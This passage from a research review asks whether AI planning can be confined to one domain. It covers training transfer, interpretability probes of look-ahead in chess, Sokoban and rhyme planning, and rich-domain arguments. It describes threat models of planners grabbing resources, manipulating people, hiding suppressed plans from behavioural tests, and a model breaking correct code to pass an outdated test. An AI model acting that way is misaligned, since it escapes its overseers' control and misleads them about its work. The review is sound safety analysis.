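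They attribute the gains to *goal-directed execution*, their term for choosing sensible subgoals, keeping track of the situation, remembering the original requirements and checking the results. In one test task, the models had to calculate how often clicks on a shop's homepage led to views of the store. The untrained model divided the two numbers the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, noticed that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided them correctly. In a software task, the untrained model wrote correct code and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model kept to the original request.

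A theatre scheduler would need these same skills to carry a plan through. But the analysts identified them from tasks that the trained model had solved and the untrained one had failed, so the examples were bound to show improvement. The broader statistics suggest that the model changed in simpler ways. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of software attempts, up from 37.5%, and the average amount of code it added fell by nearly three quarters. Testing one's work is very useful, but a model can acquire the habit without getting any better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

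There are other reasons for caution. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from evidence that such data is widely useful. They trained one model once, with no control group that received the same amount of other training. Before the reinforcement learning, the model also imitated 3,000 of Kimi K2.6's successful attempts at the office tasks, and it may have picked up Kimi's general working habits. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cause of the gain, and that better exploration, persistence or instruction-following could account for part of it.

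Whatever the mechanism, a hospital would have reason to worry about this result. If practice at office work makes an agent better at software, an agent trained hard on scheduling may also get better at things its developers never tested.

### Games, mathematics and travel

Three other studies used reinforcement learning to train models on games, mathematics or travel, then tested them on other problems. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. It trained copies of the same small model on 100 games, 100 maths problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them all on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles in areas such as algebra, graphs and games. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems and tested them on ACPBench, which asks questions about actions, their effects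 and plans. Zhu and colleagues tested their holiday planner on a separate set of trip-planning problems.

| Extra training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 games | Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| 100 maths problems | Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 62.3% |
| 100 programming problems | Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| 48,000 maths problems | Qwen3-14B | ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% |
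| 48,000 maths problems | Gemma-3-12B | ACPBench | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| 180 travel requests | Qwen3-32B | Trip planning | 11.3% | 19.5% |

In the first comparison, games produced a gain of seven and a half points, 1.2 more than maths, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that gameplay can transfer better than maths or code. But maths still produced a gain of more than six points, even though maths problems have no opponent, no hidden information and no moves that change the situation. Most of the gain from games therefore probably came from something they share with maths, such as patient step-by-step reasoning. When the same researchers tested the models on maths contests and software repairs, the results were inconclusive.

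The travel result is near transfer, from planning one kind of trip to planning another. The same model improved a little at scheduling meetings, and its success rate in a simulated customer-service job rose from 28.0% to 33.9%. A smaller model trained for longer got worse at planning trips and calendars but improved on the other five measures, so more practice in one domain can eventually hurt performance in closely related ones.

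Several other studies report gains from games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that visual games improved a model's reasoning about images and text. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which practice at Sokoban or Tetris improved performance at other games, planning problems and WebShop, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse for Sokoban and WebShop. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding a model only for winning can't distinguish general reasoning from tricks that work in one game. It adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract, and reports large improvements in maths. If transfer needs this kind of reward, that counts against Yudkowsky's argument, which predicts that hard training produces transfer automatically.

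### What could reconcile the results

The starting model matters a great deal. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same maths problems, Qwen improved at questions about planning and Gemma got worse. On a test of choosing and using tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. If the training had produced a general planning ability, both models should have improved on both tests.

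Size and pretraining may explain much of why Belcamino's model scored zero in new domains while Ritchie's improved. Ritchie's model was about seventy times as large and had presumably learned from a lot of code before its office training. It could solve a fifth of the software problems before that training, whereas Belcamino's model may have had nothing comparable to build on in its new domains. On this view, extra training transfers by improving how a model uses knowledge it already has, so it fails to transfer when that knowledge is missing.

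Another possible explanation is the variety of training tasks. A trick that works in only one spreadsheet program is of little help across 27 categories of office task, so training favours habits that work in many of them. This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's argument about shared patterns, and Hubinger's toy model of search also predicts more general methods when situations vary more. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten domains may simply have been too few. Nobody has yet run a large-scale experiment that trains otherwise identical models on ten, a hundred and a thousand formal domains to see whether transfer rises above zero.

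The training method probably matters too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same maths problems. Reinforcement learning improved the model on nearly all the tests outside reasoning, while supervised training left it no better or made it worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found a similar difference, but only limited gains outside maths with either method.

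In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) present a theoretical model of one way this could happen. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of points, and assume that a language model's next step depends only on its current point and its target. They prove that ideal supervised training makes the model reproduce the frequencies in its training examples. If ten example paths to F pass through B, and seven of them go next to C, the model goes from B to C 70% of the time when its target is F. If no example path to F passes through B, the model could do anything at B, even if separate examples show how to get from B to D and from D to F. Reinforcement learning can fill such gaps because the model tries new paths and is rewarded for those that work.

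That explains better planning within one network of points, but it isn't direct evidence about transfer to a different one. Belcamino's reinforcement-learning version also scored zero on new domains, so reinforcement learning isn't sufficient for transfer. It may not help when a model never happens to find the useful strategy.

### Was the skill already there?

Extra training might only make a model more likely to use a skill it already had, without teaching it any planning. Suppose a language model can schedule an operating theatre in two ways. It can work through the constraints one by one, which succeeds 60% of the time, or guess a whole timetable, which succeeds 5% of the time. If it uses the first method in one attempt out of ten, its overall success rate is about 10%. Suppose training on maths, which rewards careful work, then leads it to use the first method in eight attempts out of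 ten. Its success rate at scheduling rises to 49%, even though it is no better at either method.

In a mathematical model by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning changes how often a system selects each of its existing strategies, and these preferences carry over to other problems that the system represents in a similar way. This can explain why the same training helps on tasks that need the strategies it made more common and hurts on tasks that need the ones it made less common.

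They also looked for the effect in real answers. Across 240 questions, a model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before maths training and 2.66 after it, which fits the idea that training concentrates answers on strategies the model already favoured. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, while others may just have been rare, since a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

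A more direct test is to give the untrained model many attempts. In the scheduling example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in fifty tries. Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models usually did better on the first try but solved fewer problems overall than the untrained ones, as one would expect if training had narrowed the range of strategies they used. An exception was BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes, where maths training raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Even this doesn't prove that the model learned a new skill, because training could have taken a strategy the model already used once in a million tries and made it appear once in a hundred.

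Some kinds of shallow elicitation look less likely to explain the transfer. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), reinforcement learning on logic problems improved a model's performance on other tests. The improvement disappeared when the rewards were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Training the model to imitate correct proofs didn't produce it either, although the model learned the logic task well. So additional training or exposure to good proofs wasn't enough, and the model seems to have needed practice at getting the answers right.

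Whether training creates a planning skill or reveals an existing one matters less for confinement than for the theory of planning. If maths practice teaches a general planning skill, narrow training is dangerous because the skill spreads to other domains. If maths practice only brings out a skill the model already had from pretraining, the model was never confined, and a developer who tested it before that practice and found it incompetent would have been misled. The second possibility fits the evidence somewhat better, because results depend heavily on the starting model and a few hundred tasks seem too few to teach planning from nothing.

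### Chess lessons and benchmark scores

The evidence from people is mostly against far transfer. The psychologists Sala and Gobet reviewed studies of whether chess lessons improve children's maths and reasoning. They found small to moderate benefits on average, but the benefits were smaller in higher-quality studies, particularly those where the comparison group also got an engaging new activity. Chess masters tend to be more intelligent than other people, but this could be because intelligent people do better at chess and stick with it.

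A child who gains nothing in maths from chess lessons can still plan a birthday party, because the child could plan before the first lesson. The lack of transfer therefore doesn't show that planning is specialised in humans. Similarly, if extra training in one domain doesn't improve a language model's planning in others, the new skill has stayed where the model learned it, but the model may already be able to plan in those other domains. Confinement requires that it can't.

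Comparisons between AI models seem to point the other way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten well-known tests. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the rest, so much so that a single number for each model could account for 75% of the variation. This is *factor analysis*, the method psychologists use to argue for general intelligence. It treats each score as

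$$x_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + e_{mb}$$

where $x_{mb}$ is the standardised score of model $m$ on test $b$, $g_m$ is the model's general factor, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_{mb}$ is whatever is left over. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) got an even higher figure, 90%, but from only 19 models and five tests.

The equation fits equally well whether $g$ is a general reasoning or planning ability inside each model, or every skill has its own machinery and something outside that machinery makes all the skills improve together. In a primary school, shoe size and reading ability rise together because older children have larger feet and have had more lessons. Likewise, a company with more money can build a larger model and train it on more mathematics, code and history. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports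 a correlation of 0.70 between the most important factor in an analysis of 29 models and the logarithm of model size. The tests also mostly measure knowledge, maths and programming, so a factor they share may have little to do with planning.

Performance in two domains can be correlated across models even if training a model in one domain makes it worse in the other. Models that are good at household tasks may well tend to be good at laboratory tasks too, since stronger models are better at most things. But when Liu and colleagues trained one model on household tasks, its laboratory score fell by almost half.

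## How can planning be told apart from learned rules of thumb inside a network?

High scores can't show that a model plans, because a network with good enough rules of thumb will choose the same actions as one that searches through their consequences. The difference matters for confining planning, because only the network that searches could readily take on a new goal. Researchers have therefore started looking for planning in the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer.

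### Chess without a search program

The strongest chess programs all use a hand-written search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to do without one. They had the chess program Stockfish evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which would take a single copy about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict those evaluations. The transformer estimates how likely each legal move is to win and plays the move with the highest estimate, without anything outside the network building a tree of continuations.

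The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations per move. Memorised positions can't explain this, because fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, and nearly every real game soon reaches a new position.

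These results don't show whether the transformer plans. Its training data contained the results of an enormous amount of search, and it may have condensed them into heuristics for judging positions, just as the theatre scheduler could forecast overnight and follow stored rules during the day. But its 16 layers might also carry out a small search, which "without search" doesn't rule out because the phrase means only that nobody programmed one.

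Bad play isn't reliable evidence that a network can't plan, either. In completely won positions, the transformer sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. The training data may explain this, because Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so training never taught the transformer to prefer a checkmate in three moves to one in five.

The developers of the chess program Leela later designed their own transformer for playing strength in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks beat their own networks of similar size. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* brought search back by having a language model either guide a separate search program or write out a tree of possible moves as text before choosing one.

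In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed unusual positions, such as boards with three white queens, from a similar transformer's training data, then tested it on those positions and on stranger ones. A network that calculates from the rules of chess should handle these positions better than one that relies on familiar patterns.

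| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Kings with many random knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The transformer nearly always chose legal moves but often missed good ones. This fits a network that has learned the rules thoroughly and judges positions by patterns. However, it solved 54.7% of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, close to its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles.

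A network that plans may still score poorly on altered problems. It may look ahead correctly but choose badly because it misjudges the unfamiliar positions it foresees. Its choices may also be better than the score suggests. At the start of a chess game with shuffled pieces, many moves are about equally good, so missing Stockfish's top move hardly matters.

### How to look for a plan

Suppose the theatre scheduler books a hip replacement for nine o'clock, and we want to know whether it has already settled who will get a certain recovery bed at one. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read this from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input:

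1. Run the scheduler on several thousand patient lists and save its activations at nine o'clock.
2. Record which patient it gives the bed to at one.
3. Train the probe to predict that patient from the activations.
4. Test the probe on new lists, and compare it with a probe trained on the lists themselves or on the activations of an untrained network.

Without the comparison in the last step, we might think the scheduler had computed something that the probe computed itself. A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with what we are looking for. *Searching for Search*, a post by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of a probe for "king safety" in AlphaZero that might instead detect the number of pieces on the board.

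Even if a probe predicts a model's later outputs perfectly, the model may not be planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, although the model needs no plan to produce them. A failed probe is also weak evidence against planning, because the network may store its plan in a form that the probe can't read.

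*Interventions* test whether the network uses the information. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. They can also set activations to zero, or *steer* the network by adding a pattern that a probe has associated with a particular plan. If adding the pattern for "Mrs Jones gets the bed" makes the scheduler move her operation earlier, the pattern probably affects the plan.

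But a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size. It may also be impossible to change one idea alone. *Searching for Search* asks how anyone could make a network believe that the king is safe without changing its view of much else on the board. A successful intervention shows that a representation affects the choice, but not that the network worked out the choice's consequences. A network using a stored rule such as "when Mrs Jones is in the bed, operate early" would respond in the same way.

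Some networks can run for longer before they act. If extra time improves their choices, they may be using it to search, or they might just need it to carry information across a board. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't compute for longer before its next output, but it can still look many steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that finds paths through a network of points and, with $k$ layers, can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. That is nine steps with six layers and 129 with ten.

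### Leela's look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves for Leela. They switched off Leela's tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network's 15 layers. The network still had a Lichess rating of over 2,600. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it unusually easy to see where it stores information.

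In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network foresees this, it should have important information about h4 before it moves the knight. They found three lines of evidence for this kind of look-ahead across thousands of puzzles.

The first came from patching, in which they made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where White's *next* move would land did far more damage than replacing those on nearly any other square. The average effect was enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%.

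They also found components that carry this information between squares. One often copies information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, could cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. Other components follow the moves of particular pieces. When the later move was a rook move, stopping the "rook" components from passing on information about the rook's new square usually hurt the network's performance badly.

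The third line of evidence was a probe that predicted White's move two turns ahead (after its next move and Black's reply) with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained copy of the network.

The 92% figure applies to an unusual set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one clearly winning line. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since heuristics might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, since it might not have foreseen the right line. That left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original set. This selection is reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, but the figure is very weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead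 in ordinary games.

The researchers also traced only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and also analyzed longer lines. Counting both players' moves, his probes still found some information about the fifth move of a line and a little about the seventh. The component that carried information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth, so the network seems to reuse part of its method at different distances.

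To test whether the network compares moves, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the square where the follow-up to one move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests that its choice depends on the later consequences of both moves.

Cruz admits he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned thousands of patterns like "if the pawn leaves this file, the rook can give checkmate there", and these would also make the rook's future square important. The network reuses one component at several distances, which makes it less likely that it relies only on such patterns. But that component also responded much more strongly to some kinds of position than others, especially those that lead to checkmate.

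### When the plan loses to the habit

A network can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but later layers replaced it with a quieter one. Filters like those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Both groups showed signs of look-ahead. A probe could read the later move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

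Many of the forgotten solutions involved sacrifices, and Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding these solutions. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on an ordinary set of puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

Testing what a system does may not be enough to certify that its planning is confined. If the theatre scheduler fails to produce a plan for emptying a rival clinic, it may still have formed one internally, which a learned tendency towards caution then suppressed. One small change to its activations could bring the plan out.

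### Moving boxes

The best evidence of learned planning comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent learned to play through reinforcement learning and has no separate world model or search program. Its network runs the same computation three times before each move.

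Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

The researchers could then watch the routes develop. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans steadily became better predictors of its later actions.

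To check that the plans controlled the agent's behaviour, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. In 200 similar levels with two routes for pushing a box, the agent pushed it along the long one in 56% to 81% of cases. With random patterns of the same size, the long route was taken in about 30% of cases for the agent and 4% to 32% for the box, so the success rates would be misleading without this comparison.

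Two other studies of the same type of network reached similar conclusions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent's plans affect its actions and improve with more computation, and that the agent learns to pace about when it needs time to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of the network that represent a tendency to move in a certain direction, either soon or later on, and explains how other parts extend these moves into a path. It also reports that extra thinking time raised the rate of solved levels by 4.7%.

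All this would be hard to explain as a collection of heuristics, because the agent builds a sequence of future actions, revises it when it won't work, and acts on it. This supports the prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that training can produce a search that nobody programmed. But the plans consist of directions on a grid, and the "never step here" pattern has no obvious use outside a grid.

### Planned rhymes

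Most language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line is about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. Before Haiku wrote any of the second line, its activations represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

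Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. They say a model is planning for a future word if an early internal feature represents that word, and suppressing the feature removes the planned word and also changes the next word and at least one word in between. If the feature matters only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising.

By this test, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B improvised the same couplet, although it found a good rhyme. When it wrote short programs, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within the same program. In one case, it was about to write a correct formula containing a 2, and suppressing an early feature for "2" made it write a different, incorrect program. This meets the definition of planning, but the model may have been following a familiar formula rather than choosing between approaches.

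Hanna and Ameisen set a slightly different standard for planning in April 2026. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" rather than "a" if "accountant" is to follow. Only the largest model they tested in detail, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an". Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Boosting the same features in models that had failed often led them to write "an".

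The models showed weaker planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhymes. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original line had. So the models represented a target rhyme in advance but didn't work back from it to shape the line.

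A probe can find what looks like a plan in activations that the model doesn't use to choose its words. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied couplets in three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with ones from a different couplet changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it, and didn't use the copy at the line break.

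*What's the plan?* (2026) uses steering to compare models from four families. It takes the average activations for lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracts the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and adds the difference to a new run to see whether the rhyme changes. Ma and Rui also tried steering, and their results for their three largest models matched those from patching, although it needed far more data.

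### World models and bundles of rules

A network may represent the current situation accurately without planning. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Ma and Rui describe earlier work in which researchers could read the state of the board from such a network's activations, and change its moves by altering that represented state. This is good evidence of at least a partial world model. But keeping track of the discs already on the board requires no look-ahead, and the network could do it with many small rules, each covering a few squares.

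Arithmetic is a clearer case of success without a general method. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do sums with a collection of heuristics instead of an algorithm that works for all numbers. For example, one rule might show that 226 + 68 is a little under 300, and another that it ends in 4. Together they nearly determine the answer, even though neither rule can add.

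Apparent planning could also come from a combination of learned rules of thumb. If an AI scheduled operating theatres using rules that together favoured a good list of operations, it would be hard to distinguish from a planner until it was used in a hospital where the rules favoured different lists.

### What general-purpose search would look like

Finding look-ahead in one domain doesn't show that a network has general-purpose search, which in Wentworth's sense can plan for a fairly broad range of problems or goals. Part of Leela's look-ahead, for example, consists of components that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. These components are essential to how it looks ahead to a checkmate, but they would be useless for a task like scheduling an airline's flights.

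*Searching for Search* suggests looking for machinery that searches and separate machinery that supplies the goal, because a general search must take its goal as an input rather than have it built into the procedure. Such a search should also be able to simplify an unfamiliar problem by finding its constraints and breaking it into subproblems.

Suppose a network can schedule both theatres and airline crews. To show convincingly that it does this by planning, researchers would need three results. Disabling the suspected search component should ruin planning in both domains but leave abilities like grammar and factual recall intact. Otherwise the component might just help the network process its instructions. Replacing the goal represented inside the network should lead it to produce workable plans for the new goal, even if training never rewarded that goal. The network should also compare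 more than one option before choosing.

Measured against these standards, the evidence so far is as follows:

| System | Compares options | Accepts a new goal | Uses one mechanism in unrelated domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Some evidence | No test | Chess only |
| Sokoban agent | Replaces blocked routes | New routes, same goal | Sokoban only |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Represents two rhymes at once | A different rhyme | Evidence from rhymes only |
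| Qwen-3 models | No test | A different rhyme, sometimes | No: separate mechanisms for "an" and for rhymes |

None of these studies found general-purpose search. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but this was a separately trained network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Hanna and Ameisen come closest to direct evidence against a single planning mechanism. The models they studied didn't use the same circuit for every task, though the circuits often had a similar layout, in which a feature for the planned word activates others that prepare for it. They describe this result as piecemeal. They think a model first learns to plan where planning is common in its training data and most improves its predictions. If larger models also develop this way, engineers might be able to train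 a system that plans in one domain but not in another.

These studies examined models that could barely plan a rhyme, so they are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. None of them examined the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning, which penalizes a model for its own bad choices, may create more pressure to plan than learning to predict text does.

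A general search might also be hard to recognise. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer's layers can't pass information back to themselves. To use the same routine five times while computing one token, the network may have to learn five copies of it in different layers. Researchers could mistake these copies for five unrelated mechanisms. A search that works mainly with constraints might never represent the complete plans that a probe for future actions is meant to detect.

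Current language models can also plan over more steps than their fixed number of layers would allow in a single pass. They write down a subgoal, read it back and continue from there, as models trained to write out trees of chess moves do. Part of the search then happens in the text, and each pass through the network only has to supply the next step. Such a model can start from any goal that someone can put into words, such as freeing a recovery bed or persuading a rival clinic's surgeons to resign. Finding no general-purpose search within a single pass therefore wouldn't show that the model's planning is confined to hospitals.

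## Do real-world tasks have boundaries that hold a planner in?

Even if a language model can plan towards any goal that someone can put into words, its developers might be able to confine it by choosing its task carefully. A program that can only make chess moves can't do much harm, and perhaps other useful tasks would also give a planner no dangerous options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that very few would.

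### Chess as rules and chess in a room

In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two things that people call chess. In *logical* chess, the universe consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, two people sit in a room, and a player can choose moves that will probably fool this particular opponent. Arbital also lists annoying the opponent, offering them sweets or future wins, drugging them, bribing the referees, and switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking.

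Real-world chess is a *rich domain* and logical chess isn't. A domain is rich if it meets two conditions:

1. Its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through all the best ones.
2. What people know about how it works doesn't let them rule out that some event will happen, or that someone could bring about some outcome.

Logical chess arguably meets the first condition, since experts can miss strategies even in games with simple rules, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones in Go showed. It fails the second because no series of legal moves can put a third king on the board. Logical noughts and crosses fails both conditions, but a game of it between two people in a room meets both.

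The second condition matters more for confinement. Even without knowing how AlphaZero will win a game, we can be sure that it won't take any action outside the game.

Arbital argues that nearly every real task is rich because most things in the world affect many other things. As a rough estimate, it says people should give any superintelligence with more complicated options than a *provability oracle* at least a one-in-three chance of finding strategies they couldn't foresee. A provability oracle only reports whether a mathematical statement has a proof from the standard axioms. Arbital's claim is more modest than the title suggests, and it implies little about a system that is merely excellent at scheduling.

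A planner can also be connected to the rest of the world without being able to steer it. To use a connection, it has to know which of its choices produce which distant effects. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but Arbital doesn't expect any AI to find a use for this. However, people are not very good at guessing which connections are usable. An evolutionary algorithm searching for a clock circuit once arranged its transistors into a radio, which its designers had not intended.

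### When one subject can be learned without another

Arbital calls two domains separate if it is possible to learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. Arithmetic and accountancy are separate because a child can learn arithmetic without accountancy, even though nobody can learn accountancy without arithmetic. A hospital that wants a confined scheduler needs the separation to hold in a particular direction. The system must be able to learn scheduling without learning, say, persuasion, whether or not a good persuader would have to understand schedules.

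The definition ignores obstacles that engineers add on purpose, such as training a scheduler to refuse questions about budgets.

A task can require knowledge of only one subject yet have effects well outside it. A network could learn to timetable operations from tables of numbers, with no information about anyone's feelings, and its timetables would still affect the working lives of everyone in the surgical department. We therefore need to establish both how much a planner must know to do a task well and how much of the world it could steer by doing it.

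### Chess, cancer and the galaxy

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue by the LessWrong user Raemon based on a conversation with John Wentworth, argues that hard tasks need dangerous plans. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for other people. An AI that only answered questions would therefore still be dangerous because of the plans it would find.

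Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. So anyone making the argument needs to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like beating a grandmaster.

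Another commenter suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a company is neither easy nor isolated. This seems roughly right, but it leaves open which tasks are safe enough. A further commenter admitted that nobody knows how hard a task must be before any AI that can do it could also think of ways to betray its makers.

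Curing cancer is hard to classify because it involves many tasks. Designing a molecule that sticks to a given protein is fairly isolated, but testing the molecule on patients is much more like running a company.

### What scheduling and drug discovery need to know

The theatre scheduler's job also splits into parts. *Surgery scheduling heuristic considering OR downstream and upstream facilities and resources* describes block scheduling, which many hospitals use. The hospital first divides theatre time into blocks and assigns them to surgical specialties in a repeating pattern. It then puts individual operations in order within the blocks.

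Ordering the operations takes knowledge of rooms, surgical kits, recovery beds and staff availability. Dividing up the blocks also involves revenue and surgeons' power. Operating rooms may bring in 40% to 70% of a hospital's revenue, according to *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System*. *Application of Operational Research Techniques in Operating Room Scheduling Problems* describes a scheduling method that aims to maximise that revenue. *Complexity and involvement as implementation challenges* suggested that surgeons' near-absolute power in the operating room might be one reason they resisted a programme to introduce a checklist.

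Drug discovery has a similar division. A system that designs molecules for a protein someone else has chosen mostly needs to know chemistry and biology, but one that takes a drug to patients has to recruit volunteers, predict who will drop out, raise money for years of trials and satisfy regulators.

| Task | People | Money | Institutions | What a system limited to it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
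| Order operations within a block | Skills and hours | Almost nothing | Shift rules | Give more time to the specialty with the longest queue |
| Divide theatre time among specialties | Who will object, and how strongly | Revenue and costs | Who decides | Little |
| Design a molecule for a chosen protein | Human biology | Cost of ingredients | Almost nothing | Notice that the protein is the wrong one |
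| Take a drug to patients | Motives, fears and honesty | Years of funding | Regulators, hospitals, patent law | Little |

Both tasks have a fairly natural boundary, but it excludes some of the most valuable decisions. If hip patients are waiting for months while the eye surgeons' theatre stands empty on Tuesdays, reordering within blocks won't help much. A molecule that fits its protein perfectly is useless if the protein doesn't drive the disease.

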